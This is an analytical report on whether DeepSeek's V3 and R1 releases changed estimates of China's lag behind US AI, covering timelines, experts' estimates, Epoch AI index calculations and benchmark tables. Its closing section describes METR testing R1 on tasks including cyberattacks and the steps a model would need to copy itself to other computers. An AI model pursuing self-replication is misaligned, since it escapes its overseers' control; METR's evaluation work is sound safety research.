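# DeepSeek's V3 and R1 releases as a test of US–China lead estimates

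## What DeepSeek released and why it was read as a test

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company based in Hangzhou. It released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and another, R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. On many published tests, the two scored about as well as American models released only months earlier. This surprised people who believed China was far behind the United States in AI, some of whom estimated the gap in years.

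Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023. High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded eight years earlier, owned the company and funded its work. Venture investors held back because they doubted that they would get their money out quickly. Liang had started buying Nvidia graphics processors in bulk by 2021, and he reportedly obtained 10,000 A100s before the US government restricted chip sales to China. In 2024 DeepSeek described itself as a research outfit with no immediate plans to commercialise. In May of that year it released V2, a model that introduced much of the design V3 later used.

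### How developers build and compare such models

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one). In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts that saves a great deal of computation. In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model to imitate good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more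 likely.

Training compute can be measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication, and developers add up the FLOP of a whole training run. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training needs about six FLOP per active parameter per token, which for V3 gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, so a GPU-hour on a fast chip includes more computation than one on a slow chip. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on its cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a reduced version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market.

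Unlike an ordinary model, a reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI (2024), the American company behind ChatGPT, introduced the type in September 2024 with o1-preview, which it said learns in training to refine its thinking, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. The gains were largest in mathematics. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI reported 13% for its general-purpose model GPT-4o and 83% for the new reasoning model. DeepSeek's two models show the same effect, since R1 starts from V3's pre-trained parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that accompanied the release, reports that V3 solves 39.2% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, and R1 solves 79.8%.

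AIME 2024 is used here as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks let people outside a company rank models whose internals they cannot inspect. However, scores overstate a model's ability if it was trained on the questions, and a developer that reports its own results also chooses which tests to show.

Outsiders could check DeepSeek's results more easily than most because both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and invited others to train further models on R1's outputs. OpenAI keeps the parameters of its leading models private, so its results were harder to check. DeepSeek's researchers found the API for OpenAI's o1 hard to access from mainland China, so they copied the scores for the version they treated as their main rival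 from OpenAI's own reports.

### The order of the releases

R1 is always compared with OpenAI's "o" series, so the dates of the two companies' releases matter to everything that follows.

| Date | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | V2 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | |
| 20 November 2024 | | R1-Lite-Preview |
| 5 December 2024 | o1, full version, in ChatGPT | |
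| 17 December 2024 | updated o1 for developers | |
| 20 December 2024 | o3: announcement only | |
| 25–26 December 2024 | | V3: weights, then report |
| 10 January 2025 | | phone app |
| 20 January 2025 | | R1 |
| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | |

DeepSeek released a reasoning model before R1, called R1-Lite-Preview, on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's o1-preview (DeepSeek, 2024). *Reasoning Revealed* describes the two as comparable on several mathematics and problem-solving benchmarks, and notes that R1-Lite-Preview showed users its reasoning steps, while o1 did not. Anyone following the field closely therefore had two months' notice before R1 that DeepSeek was getting results with OpenAI's new method.

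R1's stated target was the 17 December version of o1. Counting from that date gives a lag of five weeks, which understates how far DeepSeek was behind. OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) describes the December version as a newly post-trained edition of the model released in ChatGPT two weeks before, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model with 34% reduced error rate* (2024) dates that release to 5 December. The 83% on the olympiad exam, which OpenAI published on 12 September, came from the next model in the series, then still in development. OpenAI therefore had something near o1's ability in its laboratory by early autumn. R1 arrived 130 days after the September announcement and 46 days after the full release.

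The order of development at DeepSeek is also complicated. R1 was built on V3, but the V3 report describes improving V3's reasoning by training it on outputs from an R1-series model, so an early version of R1 must have existed before V3 was released. For both companies, a model's release date doesn't show when the company first had it.

### A quiet December and a loud January

DeepSeek put V3's weights online on Christmas Day. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that they came with no announcement or description of the model. He also shared what may have been the first outside test, in which Paul Gauthier, who runs a leaderboard for programming tasks, placed a preview of V3 second, behind o1 and ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The technical report followed a day later (Willison, 2024, *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*). It put the training cost at $5.576 million,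 excluding earlier research and experiments. The trade press covered the release immediately, with TechNode repeating the company's claim in its headline, *DeepSeek launches new AI model with 671 billion parameters rivaling GPT-4o* (2024), but financial markets and the wider public hardly reacted.

On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to become the top-rated free app in Apple's US App Store (DealStreetAsia, *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store*, 2025). Nvidia's share price fell 17% the same day. Broadcom, another chip company, lost about as much, the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML lost more than 7%, and Alphabet lost more than 4%. Investors feared that demand for Nvidia's processors would fall if a good model needed so little computing.

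Little of what alarmed people in January was new. DeepSeek's app ran on V3, which was already a month old, and the low training cost was also V3's. R1 did give users a free reasoning model, while OpenAI was selling o1 to subscribers and charging $200 a month for unlimited use. The size of the January reaction is better evidence that few people had looked in December than that Chinese AI had advanced far in January.

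The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen supplied the phrase that stuck, "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, took up the comparison. It described R1's release in President Trump's first week in office as an apparently calculated move to rattle American confidence. In CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies noted that three other Chinese laboratories had announced models before the Lunar New Year that they claimed could match or beat o1. He thought it likely that the Chinese government had orchestrated the releases. Neither piece offers evidence beyond the timing, and a company staging a campaign would probably not have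 released V3 on Christmas Day without explanation. If the three other laboratories' claims were sound, however, DeepSeek was not an exception among Chinese laboratories.

Atalan nevertheless rejected the Sputnik label. He argued that DeepSeek and its Chinese peers depended on American hardware and drew on American research, whereas the Soviet Union had built its satellite largely without American expertise. He also thought a single launch was the wrong comparison for a contest in which each side keeps building on the other's published work. But he conceded that the gap was narrower than people had assumed.

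### The test

Before the releases, Atalan wrote, conventional wisdom gave the United States a "decisive advantage" in the most advanced language models, because its companies could afford vast amounts of computing on Nvidia's best chips and export controls kept those chips from China. A belief of this kind has consequences that one can check. Take some level of measured ability. Let *t*(US) be the date on which the first American model reached it and *t*(CN) the date on which the first Chinese model did. China's lag at that level is

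*lag = t*(CN) *− t*(US).

If Chinese AI lags American AI by two years, no Chinese model should reach a given level until two years after an American model does. A Chinese model that equals an American model only months old contradicts that estimate. If R1 equalled o1, the lag at o1's level was between 46 and 130 days by the public record. Adding another half-year for OpenAI's private work before September 2024 still puts the lag under a year.

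A match within months rules out a lag of years at that level of ability, but it doesn't show how far DeepSeek is behind the newest American model, because nobody can date a match that has not happened yet. OpenAI had announced a newer model, o3, a month before R1 came out. It reported that o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairing real software faults, where R1 scored 49.2% and o1 48.9%. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that DeepSeek had caught up with the previous model, and that whether it could close the gap to o3 would depend on its keeping up the pace. OpenAI did not release o3 until April, so in January 2025 outsiders could use R1 but not o3. The right comparison is therefore o1 if the question is about available products, and o3 if it is about what laboratories can build.

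All this also assumes that R1 matched o1. DeepSeek's announcement described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1", and the company's own table supports this for mathematics, where R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and o1 scored 79.2%. But on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the same table shows R1 at 30.1% and o1 at 47.0%. If a model has caught up in one skill but is still well behind in another, a lag estimate based only on the first will be too short.

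Suppose the measurements hold up. Three explanations could still weaken what people took from them, and they bear on different conclusions.

Within days of R1's release, FDD's brief reported that independent researchers thought the published cost figure might understate what DeepSeek had spent. A higher cost would not change the lag, since R1 appeared on the same date whatever it cost. But it would weaken the inference that drove the market, which was that a small company could do with little money what American firms did with a great deal, and hence that American spending buys no lead.

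OpenAI said that DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used the outputs of its models for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If distillation accounts for much of R1's ability, the short lag is evidence of how quickly a follower can learn from a leader whose product is on sale. It is much weaker evidence of how soon the follower could have caught up alone, or whether it could ever take the lead.

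DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips from the US company Nvidia, so its success does not show that China can build frontier models without US hardware. On this reading, China's lag was short because export controls had not yet fully cut off the supply of chips, and tighter controls could lengthen it again. The opposite reading of the same evidence was just as common in January 2025. It held that the controls had failed, since DeepSeek had managed with chips of reduced capability.

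## Estimates of China's lag before and after the releases

In June 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told a conference in Washington that China might be only three to six months behind in AI, not "years and years" (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*, Reuters). His remark fits a common account of the DeepSeek episode, in which experts had thought China was years behind and then learned that it was only months behind.

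Public estimates of China's lag support only part of that account. They fell, but much of the fall came before V3, and some of the longest estimates were about chips. The best evidence comes from people who gave more than one estimate, because a change in their numbers can't come from reporters quoting someone new. Two people, Eric Schmidt and Kai-Fu Lee, changed their estimates around the time of the releases.

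### Schmidt and Lee

After his first visit to China in three years, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt thought the country was two to three years behind the United States in AI. Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* lists chip shortages and sanctions among China's difficulties and reports his warning that premature regulation could hurt American competitiveness.

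He had abandoned this view by 18 November 2024. At a Harvard forum that day, he said the United States was falling behind China, according to Mao and Patel (2024), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*. At the same forum in October 2023, he had said the United States was leading. Neither V3 nor R1 can have changed his mind, because V3 came out five weeks after he spoke and even DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, came out two days after.

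Eric Schmidt told Bloomberg that he had been wrong to believe China was two to two and a half years behind, because Chinese companies had just released models that rivalled the best American ones (CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* reproduces the passage). He named Alibaba's Qwen and a second model whose name is garbled in the transcript (probably Tencent's Hunyuan), but he didn't name DeepSeek.

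Schmidt's reversal is better evidence of when opinion changed than of how much the gap had closed. He first estimated that the United States led by two years or more, then said it was behind. His argument at Harvard rested mostly on the inputs to AI (engineers, chips, data, electric power and government subsidies). No one else quoted in this section thought China was ahead overall.

In September 2024, Kai-Fu Lee, who used to run Google's business in China, told private-equity investors that the top Chinese companies' language models were six to nine months behind their American counterparts. He put weaker Chinese models about 15 months behind, according to NBC New York's *China's AI models lag their U.S. counterparts by 6 to 9 months*. TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) reports that by 16 October he was saying five months, at the launch of Yi-Lightning,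 a model from his own company, 01.AI. Yi-Lightning had just overtaken the 13 May version of GPT-4o on LMSYS, a public ranking in which people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. There are five months between 13 May and 16 October, so Lee seems to have counted from the American model's release to the Chinese model that beat it.

Lee gave his third figure after R1, in a March 2025 Reuters interview that appears in Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder*. He said he had previously seen "a six to nine month gap" with China behind in everything, but now thought China was probably three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few specific areas, such as infrastructure software engineering. He gave DeepSeek much of the credit, especially for working out how to train a model to reason in steps.

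Lee's estimate therefore fell by three to six months from his September figure, but by only two months from his October one. He compared the new figure with September's and left out October's. The new figure also covers less, because in September he was describing the top companies' models and in March only "some of the core technologies". A three-month lag is at least plausible for reasoning models, since R1 came out between 46 and 130 days after OpenAI's o1-series releases.

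Lee had a commercial interest throughout. In October he was promoting his own model. By March 01.AI had turned to software that helps clients use AI models, and Lee was calling it "courageous" for a start-up to keep investing in proprietary models. A short lag was good publicity for him in both periods, so he may have understated it in all three figures, but this does less to explain why the figures fell.

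### Who said "years", and about what

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, said in December 2023 that the United States was "a couple of years ahead of China". She was asking Congress for more money to enforce export controls. *Raimondo calls for beefing up tech export controls to counter China* (Breaking Defense, 2023) lists supercomputing, AI technology and AI chips as the technologies she wanted to keep from China. Just before giving the figure, she said that America led the world in advanced semiconductor design (Washington Times, 2023), so her estimate seems to have been mainly about chips.

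Her other well-known remark was clearly about chips. In April 2024 she said that the processor in Huawei's latest phone was "years behind what we have" and presented the gap as a success for the Biden administration (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024, *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'*). The comparison is very weak evidence about language models, because a Chinese developer could train on Nvidia chips, as DeepSeek did.

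In a podcast published on 3 April 2024, Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai said that Chinese technology companies were "possibly two years behind" the top American AI firms, citing OpenAI's leap ahead of the rest of the industry. Le (2024), in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*, adds that Tsai blamed US restrictions on Nvidia chips for damage to Alibaba's cloud business. Five months earlier, Alibaba had given the same restrictions as its reason for cancelling a plan to spin off that business.

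Tsai thus had a motive to stress how much the restrictions hurt, particularly because his host ran a fund that held Alibaba shares. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Alibaba co-founder and Chair* (2024) discloses a stake of almost 2%, worth $3.5 billion at the end of 2023. Still, a chairman doesn't usually volunteer to an investor that his company's field is two years behind, which makes the estimate more credible as a statement of what he believed. Alibaba's Qwen was later one of the two models that changed Schmidt's mind.

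Liang Wenfeng also used the phrase "one or two years" in an interview published in July 2024, but he was repeating a common opinion to disagree with it. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he says the real gap is between originality and imitation. He argues that Chinese companies have spent thirty years waiting for other people's inventions and making money by applying them, and that China will always be a follower if they keep doing so.

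Liang's own estimate was in computing power. He thought that the best Chinese developers needed about twice as much computing as the best foreign ones because their model structures and training methods were weaker. He added another factor of two because they got less out of their training data. Together these made a fourfold disadvantage. One can turn this into time if the leaders' efficiency improves by a known factor each year. Call the factor *g*. Then

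*lag in years = log 4 / log g.*

The fourfold disadvantage that Liang described equals a lag of two years if efficiency doubles every year, or one year if it quadruples, as Dario Amodei guessed in early 2025. This roughly matches the "one or two years" that Liang quoted. The conversion assumes that both sides have the same amount of computing, but a developer with plenty of chips could make up for inefficient training. DeepSeek was not well placed to do that; Liang said in the same interview that the bans on shipments of advanced chips were its problem and that money had never been a problem.

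By Liang's standard, a short lag would not show that China had stopped being a follower, because a company could stay three months behind indefinitely by reproducing each American advance. He also said that even OpenAI's closed approach couldn't prevent others from catching up, although copying a technology still took time and money.

### Estimates in months before R1

By the autumn of 2024, estimates of China's lag in language models specifically were often a year or less. Lee gave such estimates, and so did the experts quoted in the South China Morning Post's September article *China is a year behind US in AI models*, who thought China was about a year behind. One of them, Roey Tzezana, put the gap at six months to a year for models that generate text. The article also warned that China might have more catching up to do after o1, which OpenAI had previewed that month.

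The US government was using similar numbers by January. On 12 January 2025, eight days before R1's release, a senior White House official told reporters that estimates of the American lead in models ranged from six to 18 months. Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies, limit leaks* (2025) and Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) report the remark without naming the official, while Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports* attributes the figure to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. The White House was defending a new rule on exports of AI chips and model weights, and the official said that "every minute counts".

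That range summarized other people's estimates, and it may already reflect DeepSeek's progress, since V3 had been out for more than two weeks. But it shows that the White House was not claiming a lead of several years in models when R1 appeared.

### Estimates after R1

Shortly after R1's release, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had produced a model close to the performance of US models "7-10 months older". He compared the training dates of V3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, about two months before he wrote. Subtracting those two months gives a gap of seven to ten months.

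Release dates give a shorter lag of six months, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and V3 in late December. Training dates are a better guide to what a laboratory can do, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of when it trained Sonnet.

V3 also may not have reached Sonnet's level. Amodei wrote that Sonnet was still notably ahead on many tests and much better at real programming work. If he was right, the lag at Sonnet's level was longer than the time between the two training runs. *Anthropic CEO*, a commentary on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counters that the Sonnet that did better at programming was a later version, which users sometimes called 3.6. If that is right, Amodei took his date from one model and his evidence of superiority from another, and V3 was closer to the original Sonnet than he acknowledged.

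Amodei did not estimate a lag for R1. He thought it performed about as well as o1, but he expected such quick matches to be temporary. Companies had only just begun to use reinforcement learning for reasoning at scale, so any company with a strong pre-trained model could still get large gains for a small amount of money. He argued that this would no longer be true once everyone was spending heavily. In his view, V3's lag of seven to ten months is more informative than the shorter gap between o1 and R1, which is little help in predicting the lag for the next generation.

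He argued in the essay for stricter export controls on chips, and his company competes with DeepSeek. A lag of seven to ten months supports his argument, because it puts China close enough to worry about but far enough behind for the controls to be worth having. That is a reason to check his dates, and the release dates suggest he was not far off.

In March 2025, Gregory Allen of CSIS gave a figure that sounds much longer. He wrote that the gap had "narrowed significantly" and that even very strict export controls could not be counted on to keep the United States more than a year or two ahead. Lim (2025), in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*, reports that Allen still thought controls might be the best way to keep America's narrow lead. His year or two was an upper limit on the lead the United States could hope to hold in AI broadly, not an estimate of how far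 behind R1 or any other model was. Tsai had used almost the same number a year earlier to describe the gap at that time.

In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025), the security company Recorded Future estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind US models and that the lag was shortening. It based the estimate on benchmarks, expert assessments and Elo scores. Elo, a rating system from chess, raises a language model's score when people prefer its answers to another model's, and raises it more if the other model has a high rating. These scores are a good measure of which answers people like, but they may miss differences on tasks that few users set or can judge.

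Lee's October estimate of five months came from the same kind of vote and falls within Recorded Future's range of three to six months. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Lee compared one pair of models and Recorded Future's analysts also used other evidence. Even so, the ratings give little sign that China's lag dropped suddenly between October 2024 and May 2025.

The analysts assessed investment, talent and computing separately from models, and did not find China clearly ahead in any of the three. The White House later made the same distinction about Sacks's remark in June, explaining that his estimate of three to six months referred only to models and that Chinese AI chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. Ten days after the speech, Sacks estimated that Nvidia was one and a half to two years ahead of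 Huawei, according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025).

Sacks was arguing against domestic regulation. According to CIO Dive, he said people had thought a year earlier that America's lead was large enough for it to do whatever it wanted, which he called a "fallacy". The January estimate of six to 18 months came from the previous administration, which cited the short lead to argue for tighter rules on chip exports. The drop to Sacks's three to six months in June is therefore weak evidence of a change in the models, since both the speaker and the policy had changed. Market Briefs reports that after leaving his White House post, Sacks raised his estimate to six to nine months, again while arguing against regulation.

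### How much the estimates really moved

| Speaker | Date | Estimate | What the speaker compared | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina Raimondo | December 2023 | US "a couple of years" ahead | Mainly chips, also supercomputing and AI technology | Wanted funds to enforce export controls |
| Joe Tsai | April 2024 | China possibly 2 years behind | Technology companies | Chairman of Alibaba, which US chip restrictions had hurt |
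| Gina Raimondo | April 2024 | China "years behind" | A Huawei phone chip | Defending export controls |
| Eric Schmidt | Before November 2024 | China 2–3 years behind | AI technologies in general | Warned against early regulation |
| Liang Wenfeng | July 2024 | 1–2 years, as a common opinion; fourfold computing disadvantage, as his own | AI in general; training efficiency | Founder of DeepSeek |
| Kai-Fu Lee | September 2024 | 6–9 months; about 15 for weaker models | Language models | Founder of 01.AI, a Chinese developer |
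| Roey Tzezana | September 2024 | 6–12 months | Models that generate text | Outside expert |
| Kai-Fu Lee | October 2024 | 5 months | Top language models | Launching 01.AI's new model |
| Eric Schmidt | November 2024 | US behind; no figure | AI development in general | Warning about competition with China |
| White House official | January 2025 | 6–18 months | Models | Defending a new export rule |
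| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | 7–10 months | V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by training date | Head of a rival company; wanted stricter export controls |
| Gregory Allen | March 2025 | At most 1–2 years | The lead the US could expect to hold | Policy researcher who favoured export controls |
| Kai-Fu Lee | March 2025 | 3 months, and ahead in places | Some core technologies | 01.AI now sold help with using AI models |
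| Recorded Future | May 2025 | 3–6 months | Models, partly by Elo score | Sells analysis of security threats |
| David Sacks | June 2025 | 3–6 months; 1.5–2 years | Models; Nvidia and Huawei chips | Wanted light regulation |

Estimates of China's lag in chips hardly changed. Raimondo put it at a couple of years in December 2023, and Sacks put it at one and a half to two years in June 2025, after V3 and R1. Sacks also put the lag in models at three to six months. That is at least a year and a half shorter than Raimondo's figure, but nearly all of the difference comes from comparing models with chips.

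Estimates for models fell, though not by much after the autumn of 2024. In September and October of that year, Lee and Tzezana estimated lags of five to 12 months. After R1, estimates from Amodei, Lee, Recorded Future and Sacks ranged from three to ten months. Both ends of the range fell by two months, and the two ranges largely overlap. If the White House's January range is counted among the earlier estimates, their upper end rises to 18 months and the fall at that end becomes eight months.

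Estimates of China's lag had fallen more during 2024, from about two years to less than one. This was partly a response to new models, since Schmidt said that Qwen and another Chinese model had changed his mind. Some of the fall may also reflect disagreement between the people giving the estimates. Tsai spoke in April and Lee in September, but they might have given different answers even on the same day. These estimates all came out before DeepSeek released V3 or R1.

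That leaves a revision of perhaps two to six months attributable to V3 and R1, far less than the phrase "from years to months" suggests. This estimate depends heavily on Lee, the only one of these speakers who gave figures for models both before V3 and after R1.

The published estimates don't show how R1 changed expectations about Chinese reasoning models. In September 2024 it was unclear whether Chinese companies could follow OpenAI into reasoning models, and the experts in the South China Morning Post article thought o1 might have widened the gap. If it had, estimates of the lag should have gone back up over the following year. R1 arrived four months later with mathematics scores similar to o1's, and the estimates fell slightly instead. Someone who had expected o1 to put the United States well ahead again had good reason to change their mind in January 2025, even if they had never believed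 China was years behind.

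## Measuring how far V3 and R1 trailed

Few people who estimated China's lag said exactly which models and dates they were comparing. Measuring a lag requires specifying both, and the result depends heavily on the choice of tests and dates. R1's lag is about one month under some defensible choices and more than eight months under others.

### How Epoch AI measures the gap

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. This allows comparisons between models that were not tested on exactly the same questions. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

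To compare the two countries, Epoch AI lists every model that had the highest ECI of any model from its own country when it came out. It drops the first model on each list, because its data start in January 2023 and those two models were probably not at the true frontier. Then, for each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and works out how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that score. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. If *C*(*d*) is the best Chinese score on day *d* and *U*(*s*) is the best American score on day *s*, then

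*gap on day d = d − s*, where *s* is the latest day up to *d* on which *U*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*d*) + 1.

Between January 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The longest gap was for GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. When Joe Tsai guessed in April 2024 that China was possibly two years behind, the gap measured this way was a little under 13 months.

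The seven-month average covers every day, including the days between strong Chinese releases. Once a better American model is out, the gap grows by a day each day until a stronger Chinese model appears, and then it drops. A lag measured on the day of a Chinese release, such as R1's, is therefore a low point, and comparing R1's lag with the average makes R1 look more exceptional than it was.

### R1's lag, worked by hand

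DeepSeek took the lead among Chinese developers in late 2024, according to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025), so V3 and R1 are the right Chinese models to use for that winter. These are the scores and dates that Epoch AI gives for them and for OpenAI's reasoning models:

| Model | Date | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.25 | 130.1–138.5 |
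| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.44 | 131.1–138.0 |
| o1 | 5 or 17 December 2024 | 142.28 | 140.0–143.9 |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 136.51 | 132.4–138.3 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.33 | 136.9–141.2 |

R1 scores 139.33, and the one-point allowance raises the threshold to 140.33. o1-mini scores below that threshold and o1 scores above it, so o1 was the first American model to pass it. R1's lag is therefore the time from o1's release to R1's on 20 January.

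o1 has two dates in the table, the earlier for ChatGPT users and the later for developers. Counting from 17 December gives R1 a lag of 34 days, or 1.1 months. Counting from 5 December gives 46 days, or 1.5 months. There is also a case for 12 September, when OpenAI published its first results for o1. Counting from then gives 130 days, or 4.3 months.

Neither December date for o1 fits the stated minimum gap of four months. V3 falls even further short, since the rule gives it a gap of 21 days if o1 dates from its ChatGPT release, or nine if it dates from 17 December. The published minimum is therefore inconsistent with either the rule as Epoch AI describes it or the scores in its table.

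A slightly different rule comes close. It counts from the release of the last leading American model that the Chinese model equalled or beat, rather than from the day a better American model appeared. For R1, that model is o1-mini, so the lag is again 130 days. For Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025, which scored 145.26, it is a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March, exactly four months earlier. If Epoch AI used this rule, both results agree with its minimum.

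V3 is still an exception, since it equalled o1-mini after 105 days, just under three and a half months. This may be because the table gives the original V3 and an improved version from March 2025 the same score, 136.51. If the calculation dated that score to March, R1 would already have beaten it, and V3 would never have counted as China's best model. That would remove the exception, but it's only a guess. The shared score also means that 136.51 may be too high for the December version.

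Counting from o1-mini overstates R1's lag, because R1 scored almost three points higher, while counting from o1 understates it, because o1 scored about three points higher than R1. A straight line from o1-mini's score on 12 September to o1's score on 5 December passes R1's score on about 24 October, which puts R1 about 88 days behind. The date is artificial, because no American company released a model of exactly that ability in October, but the estimate doesn't jump when a score changes slightly.

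Under the rule as written, a small change in R1's score can produce a large change in the gap. If R1 had scored 141.28, two points more than it did, it would have been within a point of o1. The rule would then have counted the leading American model as no better than R1 on 20 January, and the gap would have been zero. The upper end of R1's confidence interval is 141.20, just below that score, and the lower end is close to o1-mini's score. These data show that R1's lag was between about one month and about four, but they are not precise enough to choose a figure within that range.

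### What the developers reported

An index combines strengths and weaknesses that the individual benchmarks show separately. DeepSeek's researchers published the following percentages in *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | V3 | o1 (December 2024) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
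| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA: short factual questions | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| AIME 2024: contest mathematics | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider Polyglot: editing code in several languages | 16.0 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |

V3 beats GPT-4o on every row except SimpleQA. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet it wins three rows and loses three, and its lead on MMLU is only 0.2 points. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes V3 as comparable to both models. It says V3 ranks first in competition programming and slightly below Sonnet on engineering tasks, although V3 trails Sonnet by nearly nine points on SWE-bench Verified. V3 also beats both American models on a Chinese-language version of SimpleQA, so its weakness in factual recall is partly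 specific to English.

The estimated lag depends on which model version in the table V3 is compared with. V3 came out seven and a half months after the May version of GPT-4o, but only nine weeks after the October version of Sonnet. V3 was clearly better than GPT-4o on these tests, so seven and a half months is too long for most of the skills they cover. Whether nine weeks is too short depends on how much weight one gives to software repair and science, where Sonnet was ahead, relative to mathematics, where V3 was far ahead.

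R1's table has a similar pattern. R1 is level with o1 in mathematics and software repair, but trails it by one point on MMLU, four on GPQA Diamond, eight on Aider Polyglot and 17 on SimpleQA. R1's lead of 0.6 percentage points on AIME 2024 means little, because it equals less than a fifth of one problem in a 30-problem contest.

Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, written shortly after the release, reports a consensus among early users that R1 was mostly less capable than o1 but well ahead of other companies' models on many reasoning tasks. It quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who put R1 "a notch below o1". R1 also handled long inputs and follow-up questions poorly, and the table shows neither weakness. Second Thoughts suspected that people rated R1 too highly because it wrote in a livelier style than o1 and let them read its full reasoning. Even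 so, an ECI between o1-mini and o1 fits what these users said.

All six benchmarks have public questions, so a model may have trained on them, or its developer may have kept adjusting it until it did well on that kind of question. The analysis *how far behind are open models*, posted on the forum LessWrong, compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two. That ratio comes from models much newer than R1, and some of the eight are only partly private. But it is a good reason to want tests of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek neither chose nor ran.

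### METR's tests on long tasks

METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, tests whether AI models can complete long tasks on their own. It keeps most of its tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists an evaluation of V3 published on 12 February 2025 and one of R1 published on 5 March, both done without DeepSeek's involvement. METR had evaluated o1-preview in partnership with OpenAI.

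METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a test of R1 on 76 tasks covering cyberattacks, software engineering, AI research and the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Each task required the model to plan, run commands on a computer, look at the results and try again.

METR first measured how long the tasks take people. It paid experts to attempt them in the same environment the models used, and discarded failed attempts. The times ranged from five minutes to eight hours. METR estimated the times for 18 tasks that needed expertise its experts didn't have.

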